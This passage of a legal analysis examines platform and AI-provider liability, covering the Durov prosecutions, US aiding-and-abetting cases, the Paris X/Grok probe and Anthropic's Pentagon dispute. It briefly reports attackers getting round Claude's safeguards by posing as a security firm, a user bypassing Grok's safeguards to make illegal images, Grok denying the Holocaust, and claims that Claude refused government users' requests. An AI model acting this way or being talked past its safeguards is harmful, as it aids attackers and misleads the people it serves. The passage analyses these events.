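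The same words can have a different legal result in a different setting. Lawfare distinguishes between an AI-generated picture that a user posts on X, which the platform merely hosts, and a reply in which Grok says the picture is real. If a user posts a fake image of Captain K beside the missile launcher and Grok calls it authentic, X hosts the image, but Grok's reply is its maker's own statement.

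A court order against an assistant is harder to obey than one against Telegram, because deleting one answer doesn't stop the assistant from making the same claim in another. In the Munich case, Google's system had already started producing a different overview that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But the publisher reported that a search on 10 February, eight days after its first complaint, again returned much of the original accusation. A provider that promises Captain K a correction would therefore have to keep testing its assistant with new questions about the station.

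## Knowledge and complicity: when a provider answers for its users' crimes

Once Captain K has sent his hospital records, the company can no longer claim ignorance. Knowledge matters even more in criminal law, where companies and their managers can be punished over their users' crimes. A person is normally complicit in a crime only if someone else commits it and the person both helps and has a guilty state of mind. Any popular messaging platform helps its criminal users to some extent, so most disputes are about state of mind.

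### Four states of mind

Suppose a channel recruits teenagers to set fire to railway equipment. The company that runs the platform could be in any of four states of mind.

| State of mind | Example | Usual legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| General awareness | The company knows that some of its users recruit arsonists | Normally too little for complicity in France or the US |
| Specific notice | The police send it the channel's name and copies of the posts | A host in the EU has to act quickly or lose its safe harbour |
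| Refusal to act | It reads the notice and leaves the channel open | Can support a charge in France, but is rarely enough in the US |
| Intent to help | It wants the arsonists to succeed, or designs its service for them | Complicity in both countries |

A host that loses a safe harbour is liable only if a court finds that it broke some other law.

A company can intend to help criminals without notice of any particular crime. Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers, and its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2018. A company also can't always protect itself by not reading the notices it receives, because American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

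Under French law, an accomplice must help knowingly but need not share the criminal's aims. In 2021, France's highest criminal court applied this rule in a case about payments that the cement company Lafarge allegedly made to armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State. It held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knows that a group is committing or about to commit them, and its help makes them easier to commit. The statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower and covers people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime.

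Lafarge was accused of an act, paying money, while the complaints against Telegram are mostly about failures to act. A French prosecutor can reply that Telegram helped by running the service, and that ignoring warnings shows it did so knowingly.

### The French case against Durov

Four days after police arrested Durov near Paris, investigating magistrates placed him under formal investigation. French magistrates take this step when they find serious or consistent evidence that a person may have taken part in an offence, and the case can still end without a trial. The magistrates set bail at five million euros, according to AFP's *French prosecutors charge Telegram founder Pavel Durov with 'complicity' in illegal acts* (2024). Durov also had to stay in France and report to a police station twice a week, Semafor reported.

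Several of the charges accuse Durov of complicity in what Telegram's users did, including drug trafficking, fraud, and possessing and distributing sexual images of children. The most serious of these charges concerns running an online platform to enable illicit transactions as part of an organised group, which carries up to ten years in prison. France created this platform offence in 2023 for operators who knowingly allow the sale of manifestly illegal things.

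Other charges concern Telegram's own conduct. One is that Durov refused to give the authorities information they needed for lawful interception. A French legal commentary on the case (Dufourq, 2024) also lists three charges of supplying or importing encryption tools without the required declarations, along with charges of money laundering and criminal association.

Paris prosecutor Laure Beccuau complained of a "near total absence" of response from Telegram and Durov to French investigators' requests for cooperation. If that is accurate, it supports the charge of withholding information more directly than it supports the complicity charges. A company asked for a suspect's phone number learns that the police suspect somebody, but it may not learn what the suspect did. The police may even want the account to stay open so that they can watch it. To prove complicity, prosecutors would need to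 show that Telegram learned of particular crimes and kept serving the people committing them. They would also need to connect that knowledge to Durov himself, since a chief executive doesn't read every letter his company receives.

Durov defended himself on his own channel in September 2024, arguing that a country unhappy with an internet service usually acts against the service itself, and that charging a chief executive with crimes third parties commit on his platform was misguided. He added that nobody would build new tools if they could be held personally responsible for every abuse of them. He also said that Telegram had a representative in the EU who answered requests, and that he had personally helped the French authorities set up a hotline about terrorist threats.

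The argument that a manager should not answer for third parties' crimes is a good objection to punishing him for general awareness. Telegram has so many users that its chief executive inevitably knows some of them are criminals. The argument is much weaker if he is charged with refusing to act on specific notice, because he would then be answering for his own decision. It doesn't address the charges about encryption and withheld information, which are not about crimes by third parties.

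When magistrates first questioned Durov in December 2024, he denied creating Telegram for illicit use but acknowledged a growing criminal presence on it and promised stronger moderation, according to eNCA's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app*. He thereby admitted only general awareness. The same article cites sources in organised-crime cases who found Telegram more cooperative after the arrest. That cooperation may count in his favour at sentencing if a court convicts him, but it can't establish what he knew earlier. It also shows that Telegram could have done more before the arrest.

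The French authorities have gradually lifted the restrictions on Durov. From July 2025 he could stay in the United Arab Emirates for up to two weeks at a time, and in November 2025 they ended his travel ban. In early July 2026 he returned to the Paris court for a fourth round of questioning, which lasted more than six hours, according to *Французские следователи опять допросили Дурова* (2026), a report in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета. The magistrates had still not sent the case to trial.

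After Durov's fourth questioning in France, his lawyers said that nothing had confirmed the accusations in the almost two years since the magistrates made them, according to KP.UA's *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте*. They have also challenged the constitutionality of the case and asked for a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice. It is fair to criticize the delay, particularly because Durov has had to live under restrictions. But the delay is not strong evidence that the case lacks substance, because French magistrates keep what they collect during an investigation confidential.

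### The Russian case against Durov

On 29 July 2026 the FSB announced that it had charged Durov with aiding terrorist activity and placed him on an international wanted list. It accused Telegram of failing to remove channels, chats and bots that Ukrainian intelligence and banned groups had allegedly used to coordinate attacks, sabotage and fraud. According to *Russia Charges Telegram Founder Durov With Aiding Terrorism* (2026), a report by OCCRP, an international network of investigative journalists, the FSB claimed that these crimes had caused "numerous human casualties" but did not identify specific incidents or present evidence.

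A related, more detailed FSB announcement alleged that Ukrainian intelligence had recruited young Russians through DaiVinchik, also called Leo, a popular dating bot on Telegram. It said the authorities had detained 46 people aged 12 to 22 in 16 regions since July 2025, allegedly after recruiters persuaded them to attack police officers and set fire to transport, energy and communications infrastructure. OCCRP notes that nobody could independently verify the claims.

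RFE/RL's *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'* reports that Russia designated Durov a "terrorist" and "extremist" two days after announcing the charge. No court had tried him. The designation came shortly before parliamentary elections in September and a year after Russia began restricting Telegram, so the prosecution may have been partly meant to pressure the company.

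The Moscow Times gives the maximum sentence as 15 years, but other reports differ, probably because the offence falls under article 205.1 of Russia's criminal code, which has several parts with different penalties. The article covers recruiting, arming, training or financing people for terrorism, as well as deliberately assisting it. As written, the offence requires something close to intent to help, but the FSB's public accusation describes only a failure to remove content.

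Durov had already responded in February 2026, when reports of the investigation first appeared, by accusing the authorities of inventing pretexts to limit access to Telegram and calling Russia "a state afraid of its own people". After the July announcement, Telegram's account on X posted an old photograph of him raising his middle finger. Neither reply addressed whether the FSB had told Telegram about the channels. Telegram's reported mass removals for the Russian regulator suggest that it received many notices from Russia and acted on many of them. A prosecutor could therefore argue that Telegram chose which notices to ignore, but would still have to show that it ignored notices about the channels that led to attacks.

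### Can one rule treat the two cases differently?

Both governments blame Durov for crimes committed by people he probably never met, and both accusations rely heavily on what Telegram failed to do.

| | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged failure | Ignoring investigators' requests and allowing illegal trade | Leaving up channels, chats and bots |
| Alleged crimes by users | Mostly ordinary crime, such as drug dealing and child abuse images | Sabotage and attacks, allegedly for a state at war with Russia, and fraud |
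| Who brought the charge | Investigating magistrates | The FSB, a security service of a belligerent |
| Durov's position | Attends questioning with his lawyers and can challenge the case | Wanted, and listed as a terrorist before any trial |

It would be easy to conclude that France's case is legitimate because its courts are more independent and Russia's is not because Russia invaded its neighbour. Those facts affect how far anyone should trust the accusations. But they don't tell a company what to do with a particular notice, and a rule that depended on which government sent it would not be impartial. A better rule would make a provider criminally responsible for leaving something up only if:

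1. it had notice of an identifiable account or post;
2. the conduct would be a serious crime whichever side committed it;
3. the notice came with evidence, or an independent court had reviewed it; and
4. the provider could stop the conduct without cutting off large numbers of other people.

A channel that sells images of child abuse or pays a 12-year-old to attack a police officer meets the second condition in every country. If the FSB sent Telegram proof of such recruitment and Telegram did nothing, Telegram would be at fault under the rule, just as it would be for ignoring a similar French notice. The rule would also apply to Russian recruiters who use Telegram to hire Ukrainian teenagers. The dating bot is a harder case, because closing it would also affect people who only want to meet someone. Removing the recruiters' accounts would be a more reasonable demand.

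A bot that lets civilians report the position of enemy troops fails the second condition. Armies have always collected such information, and each government calls it treason only when the other side benefits. Russia can prosecute the person who sends the report, but Telegram would not be an accomplice to terrorism for carrying it. The same would be true of a Russian channel that published the locations of Ukrainian air defences. Ukraine would find this hard to accept, since such a post can get soldiers killed. A government may have good reason to order the post's removal, but that is a much milder measure than imprisoning the platform's founder.

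The French charges don't all pass either. Failing to declare an encryption tool breaches French regulations, but it would be strange to treat that as complicity in someone else's crime. Under the rule, one omission can be culpable and another excusable, but the results don't divide neatly by country. The Russian case as published fails mainly because the FSB has identified no incident and shown no evidence. If it provided both, some of its accusations would deserve serious consideration.

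### The narrower American approach

American law gives platforms much more protection, even when the user is an armed group. On 1 January 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that lets American victims of terrorism claim damages from anyone who "aids and abets" an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their services to recruit and raise money, had recommended its posts to likely sympathisers, and had done too little to remove them.

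In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's aiding-and-abetting claim against Twitter. Aiding and abetting has three elements: someone commits a wrong, the defendant is generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and the defendant knowingly and substantially assists the wrong. The family had satisfied the first two but not the third. General awareness is therefore necessary under the American test but not enough to make a company liable.

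The court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so the less a defendant helped, the stronger a victim's proof of a guilty mind must be, and vice versa. The companies had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and their recommendation systems matched content with users regardless of what the content was. The family had not alleged that the gunman or Islamic State used the platforms to plan the attack. Their claim therefore rested mostly on the companies' failure to act, and the court found no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service illegally. It added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not amount to aiding this attack.

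The FSB's accusation goes further than the family's by alleging that people used Telegram to coordinate attacks. An American court would ask which attacks, through which accounts, and what Telegram did to help beyond providing its normal service. The court in *Taamneh* left room for liability where a company's help is so "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" that it assists every act of a criminal enterprise, but nothing the FSB has published comes close to showing that.

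Notice of specific offences ultimately made no difference in a later case about music piracy. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, relying on more than 163,000 notices of infringement, and a jury awarded them a billion dollars. They argued that Cox had knowingly kept repeat offenders online to preserve its income while disconnecting customers who did not pay, as Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) recounts.

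On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) reversed the finding against Cox, holding that "mere knowledge" that customers will infringe does not establish intent. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have kept other grounds for holding companies liable for their customers' wrongs, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) and SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

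If the music companies' account was right, Cox had specific notice and refused to act, yet it still won. In the EU, a host in the same position would lose its safe harbour. However, *Cox* is a copyright case, and *Taamneh* interpreted a single terrorism law. Congress can require more, as it does by requiring American platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it.

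The American approach would protect Telegram from most of the Russian accusations and probably from several of the French ones. It keeps a government from treating every post a platform fails to remove as a crime. It also lets a platform receive a detailed warning about a recruiter and leave the account open without being liable to the eventual victims.

### What an AI provider knows

A phone company carries calls without listening to them. A hosted AI model has to process the meaning of a request to answer it, and the provider's safeguards may also check the request for signs of harm. A victim's lawyer could argue that an AI provider therefore knows about every crime its users discuss with the model.

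That argument fails because a company can process a message without knowing what it says. Telegram's servers also decrypt ordinary chats, but that doesn't mean Durov has read them. An automated flag is better evidence of knowledge, but most flags can be wrong even when the system that raises them is accurate. A provider might receive a billion requests a day, 10,000 of them from people planning serious crimes. If its system catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will raise 9,500 correct flags and 999,990 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred will be right. A prosecutor who treated each flag as specific notice would blame the company for not acting on about a million false flags a day.

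The company's position changes when an employee reviews the conversation and concludes that the user is planning an attack. The company then has specific notice in the user's own words, which is better notice than most platforms get. If it leaves the account open, it has refused to act. Repeated serious flags on one account might also be enough, at least if the company deliberately avoided looking.

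How much a provider can know also depends on where its model runs. Anthropic cannot see the prompts sent to Claude Gov, so it can have general awareness of how armies use AI but no direct knowledge of a particular request. The developer of an open-weight model usually learns even less about what people do with their copies. A law that punished knowledge alone would give providers a reason to prefer arrangements where they see nothing.

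### Reports on state-run accounts

Some providers look for misuse and publish what they find. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. One Russian group, which OpenAI called Bad Grammar, used the company's models to debug a program for a Telegram bot and to write short political comments in Russian and English. The group then posted them in Telegram discussions aimed at people in Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States.

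OpenAI was better placed than Telegram to recognise the operation, although the comments reached the public only on Telegram. OpenAI could see one customer ordering comments for several invented people and getting help with the software to post them. To Telegram, the comments looked like anyone else's bad-tempered remarks about politics.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which it concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few. The attackers got round Claude's training partly by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, closed accounts as it identified them and notified targeted organisations.

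A model can thus give a criminal a lot of help without the company knowing, because the criminal has lied about the purpose. Claude's assistance was far more substantial than hosting a post, so under the test in *Taamneh* a victim would need to prove less guilty knowledge. But Anthropic had no apparent wish to help, and it closed the accounts after finding out. On those facts, it does not seem complicit even under French law. The answer could be different if a provider recognised such a group and kept it as a paying customer.

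The companies write these reports themselves, choose which cases to publish, and have an interest in appearing vigilant. The reports contain little information about undetected operations. They still show that a provider can sometimes link an account to a state, which makes it harder for that provider to claim general ignorance the next time.

This gives companies a reason not to investigate their users, since learning more may increase their legal risk. Under article 7 of the EU's DSA, an intermediary does not lose its safe harbour merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. An AI provider that is not an intermediary for the text its model writes can't count on that protection. Lawmakers should give it similar protection for searching, but not for ignoring an influence operation that it finds.

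### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

The Paris cybercrime unit that pursued Durov has also been investigating X since January 2025, after a French lawmaker's report that biased algorithms had distorted the platform. The unit widened the investigation after Grok produced sexual deepfakes of real people and posts that allegedly denied the Holocaust, which is a crime in France, according to *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* (Petrequin, 2026). In a widely shared French post, Grok claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". It later wrote that this was wrong and that the post had been deleted.

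Investigators searched X's French offices in February 2026 and invited Elon Musk and the company's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended. X has denied wrongdoing, and Durov publicly sided with Musk and compared the investigation with the one into himself, as Brussels Signal (2026) reports. The US Justice Department reportedly sent a letter refusing to help and calling the case politically charged. The Paris prosecutors replied that they knew of no such letter and stressed their independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

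On 6 May the Paris prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if the five did not respond to a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. According to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), the head of the cybercrime unit, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in late August, in a forthcoming book. This suggests that the judges had not yet placed him under one. Arguing the case in a book while judges are considering it also makes accusations of bias easier to believe.

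One of the suspected offences in the X case is running a platform to enable illicit transactions, which also features in the case against Durov. But Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, points out that Telegram was notoriously reluctant to cooperate before the arrest and that huge criminal markets flourished on it, whereas X enforces its rules, though imperfectly. Prosecutors will therefore need stronger evidence that X refused to act on notices than a comparison with Telegram.

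Grok raises a problem that Durov's case does not. When someone uploads an illegal picture to X, that user is the main offender and X is at most an accomplice, so the prosecutors describe the suspected offence involving sexual images of minors as complicity. They do not use that word for the AI-generated sexual content, where the suspected offence is distribution, or for the Holocaust denial, which they describe as "facilitated" by Grok. This wording comes from a press release, which is not a precise statement of the charges, but the difference makes sense. If a user asks a neutral question and Grok denies the Holocaust, no one outside xAI has committed a crime that the company could have assisted.

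Deepfakes usually involve a user who can be held responsible. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026 for allegedly bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images. Someone who works hard to defeat a safeguard deserves most of the blame for the result. Blaming the user is much less persuasive if the system produces such images for anyone who asks. Once the images were causing worldwide outrage, xAI had notice that Grok was producing them, though not of every user who was generating them.

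The prosecutors have also suggested that someone may have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. They passed this suspicion to the American authorities in March. This is the most serious accusation because it would mean the companies acted intentionally, but the prosecutors have not published evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that xAI released a product with weak safeguards and was slow to fix them.

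Carelessness of that kind is hard to punish under laws that require knowledge. Nobody at xAI wrote the sentence about typhus, and probably nobody there read it before it appeared. xAI corrected and deleted it, which counts in its favour. But xAI then knew that Grok could deny the Holocaust in answer to an ordinary user, so it would have a much weaker excuse if it left the model unchanged and Grok did it again.

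## Compelled assistance: state demands for user data and for military use

States punish companies for refusing to help them as well as for helping criminals. A state may order a company to reveal who its users are and what they have written, or it may want to use the company's product in military operations. Telegram has mostly faced orders to hand over user data, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 concerned military use.

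### Russia's demand for Telegram's keys

In July 2017 the FSB ordered Telegram to supply the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying that these users had switched on secret chats, which it could not decrypt without building a weakness into the app for everyone. A Russian court fined the company, and Russia first tried to block Telegram in April 2018.

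Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user in Russia, challenged the order because he feared for his own messages. He lost in the Russian courts and went to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in *Podchasov v. Russia* on 13 February 2024. The judges found a breach of his right to respect for his private life and correspondence. Their reasoning had three steps:

1. Russian law made messaging companies store the content of everyone's communications for six months, and records of who contacted whom for a year. Storage on that scale interferes with privacy even if no official ever looks at the data.
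2. The security services could reach the stored data without showing the company a judge's permission, so the law did not protect people adequately against abuse.
3. An order to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages can't be confined to suspects, because the company would have to weaken the encryption for all its users. Criminals could exploit the same weakness, and the police have other ways to investigate. The demand was therefore disproportionate.

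The ruling changed nothing in Russia, which had left the European human rights system in 2022. The court could decide the case only because the events predated Russia's departure. Other European governments that want access to encrypted messages do have to take the ruling into account.

But the third step applies to less of Telegram than the company's reputation suggests. Telegram holds the keys to ordinary cloud chats, so it could decrypt one suspect's chats without weakening anyone else's encryption. If a judge approved an order limited to those chats, Telegram would need another ground for refusing.

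### What Telegram has disclosed

By its own figures, Telegram disclosed user data in the United States far more often after it widened its disclosure policy in September 2024. It fulfilled 14 American requests, affecting 108 users, in the first nine months of that year. Over the whole year it fulfilled 900, affecting 2,253 users, so about 98% of those were fulfilled in the last three months.

The new wording probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Once police forces heard that Telegram was answering, they had a reason to send more requests. French prosecutors had also just complained publicly that it ignored theirs. In October 2024, Durov played down the change, pointing out that Telegram had fulfilled more than 2,000 requests in India in each of the first three quarters of the year, before the new policy. That supports his claim that disclosure was nothing new, but it is hard to reconcile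 with the policy at the time, which allowed disclosure only about confirmed terror suspects.

These figures also can't show how Telegram treats the war. Telegram publishes them through a bot that gives each user the numbers for one country, without separating requests about sabotage or treason from requests about drug dealing.

### Orders for AI conversations

An AI provider has a weaker case against such an order than Telegram had in 2017. Providers of hosted models usually store conversations in readable form, so they can copy one user's conversations for the police without making anyone else less secure. The argument about encryption in *Podchasov* therefore doesn't help them.

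The first two steps of that judgment apply much better to AI providers. If a government at war required every AI provider to keep all conversations for six months and give the security service direct access to them, that law would have the same faults as the Russian one, whether or not the conversations were encrypted.

Conversations with an assistant can also be more revealing than the data Telegram hands over. A soldier's questions to a chatbot might show that he is injured, frightened or thinking of deserting. But his questions usually reveal less about whom he knows, which is often what an intelligence service wants most.

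The published numbers of government requests are small so far. OpenAI reported dozens per half-year in 2024, when its service already had hundreds of millions of users. Those figures are now dated, because few investigators thought of asking at the time. In 2025, American investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from prompts he had shared with an undercover agent.

An order of that kind requires the provider to identify whoever typed particular words. It was reasonable in that case because the investigators already had a suspect's exact prompts. A belligerent could use the same method to demand the name of everyone who had asked about a particular air base, which would expose journalists and worried neighbours along with spies. A provider should resist such an order for the reason the European court gave, that it reaches people nobody suspects.

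The surest way to protect user data is not to keep it, but providers don't always have that choice. In May 2025 an American judge in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The requirement to keep new chats ended in September. If providers deleted everything immediately, they would also lack the records they need to find state-run influence and hacking operations like those OpenAI and Anthropic have reported.

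### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting machines kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had not regarded these limits as a security risk before the dispute.

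In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December until early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

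Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI enabled forms of it that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

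On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth added that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

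The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its own orders first when it needs goods for national defence. Whether it can force a company to sell on terms it has never offered is much less certain. Regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act. That threat was also hard to reconcile with the other one, because the first implied that the government needed the product and the second that the product was too dangerous to keep.

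Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic itself was still to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

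The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that a deal was "very close".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each law in a different court. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the newer law. The two courts reached opposite results within a month.

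| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk? | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Can an open contractual limit count? | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, the supplier's motive doesn't matter |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
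| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

### The San Francisco judgment

Judge Rita Lin began with the Pentagon's fear, raised in a four-page memorandum by Michael, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a deployed model, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before delivering it.

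Lin did not find this convincing either. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install one. Many other software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The only difference the government could identify was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, mostly because of things the company had said.

That led Lin to find that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance in his announcement. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years while receiving clearances and praise, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement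 became public.

She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the procedure in the 2010 law. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but the records contained only a formulaic statement that they wouldn't. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

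Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors had no legal basis, as the government conceded. Lin rejected only Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim against the president and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The judgment is most convincing about the breadth of the punishment, because stopping a housing regulator from using Claude does nothing to protect soldiers. The finding about motive is easier to dispute, because Anthropic refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon in the same few weeks, and Hegseth's angry announcement dealt with both. But the government had to show that the refusal alone would have led to the same measures, and Michael's "very close" email made that difficult.

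### The Washington judgment and the dissent

The appeals court had shown some sympathy for the government from the start, declining in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, worried about how unpredictable Claude might be, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

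Judges Katsas and Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that everything in this definition is a hostile act.

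The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of "manipulate" and "deny". To manipulate something can mean to control it skilfully, and to deny something can mean to decline to grant it. A company does both when it builds limits into a model that prevent its customer from using it in certain ways. In a phrase CCIA quotes, the majority held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

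*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also pointed to occasions when restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. These incidents look less serious in the San Francisco record. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security agencies. An unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

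The majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation, so it found no breach of free speech. It left the president and the secretary of war to weigh the risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She read the 2018 law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception. In her view, the majority's definition made any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considered unreasonable a definite manipulator, not just a possible one. Such a restriction might be a licence that limited how many soldiers could use a mapping program.

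Both readings have some support in the text. The majority can point out that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But lawyers usually read a catch-all phrase in light of the items before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind.

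The best reason to prefer Henderson's definition is that the majority's is so broad. If a contract term that both sides openly agreed to can count as manipulation, the law no longer distinguishes a spy from a stubborn supplier. The majority would probably answer that a soldier whose software refuses an order is in the same danger either way. That is true, but the Pentagon can read a contract before signing it and has no such chance to discover a saboteur's plans.

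The two judgments can both be correct interpretations of the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. They conflict on speech and fair procedure, where the courts applied the same Constitution to largely the same events.

### After the judgments

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not ruled on the petition by mid-November.

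Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The San Francisco dispute may not be over either. The government appealed Lin's first, temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

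For now, Lin's judgment leaves civilian agencies free to use Claude, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon exclude it from military systems and from contractors' work on them. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers at Blank Rome for Law360, advises contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious contractor might do so even for non-military work, which would achieve much of what Hegseth's unlawful ban was meant to do.

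The government has not acted consistently. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports cited in the San Francisco judgment, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying the model.

### Who decides how an army uses a model?

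The case for the Pentagon doesn't depend on whether Anthropic was disloyal. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights.
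2. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses of its product makes part of that decision itself.
3. Once forces depend on a product, they can't easily replace it during a war.
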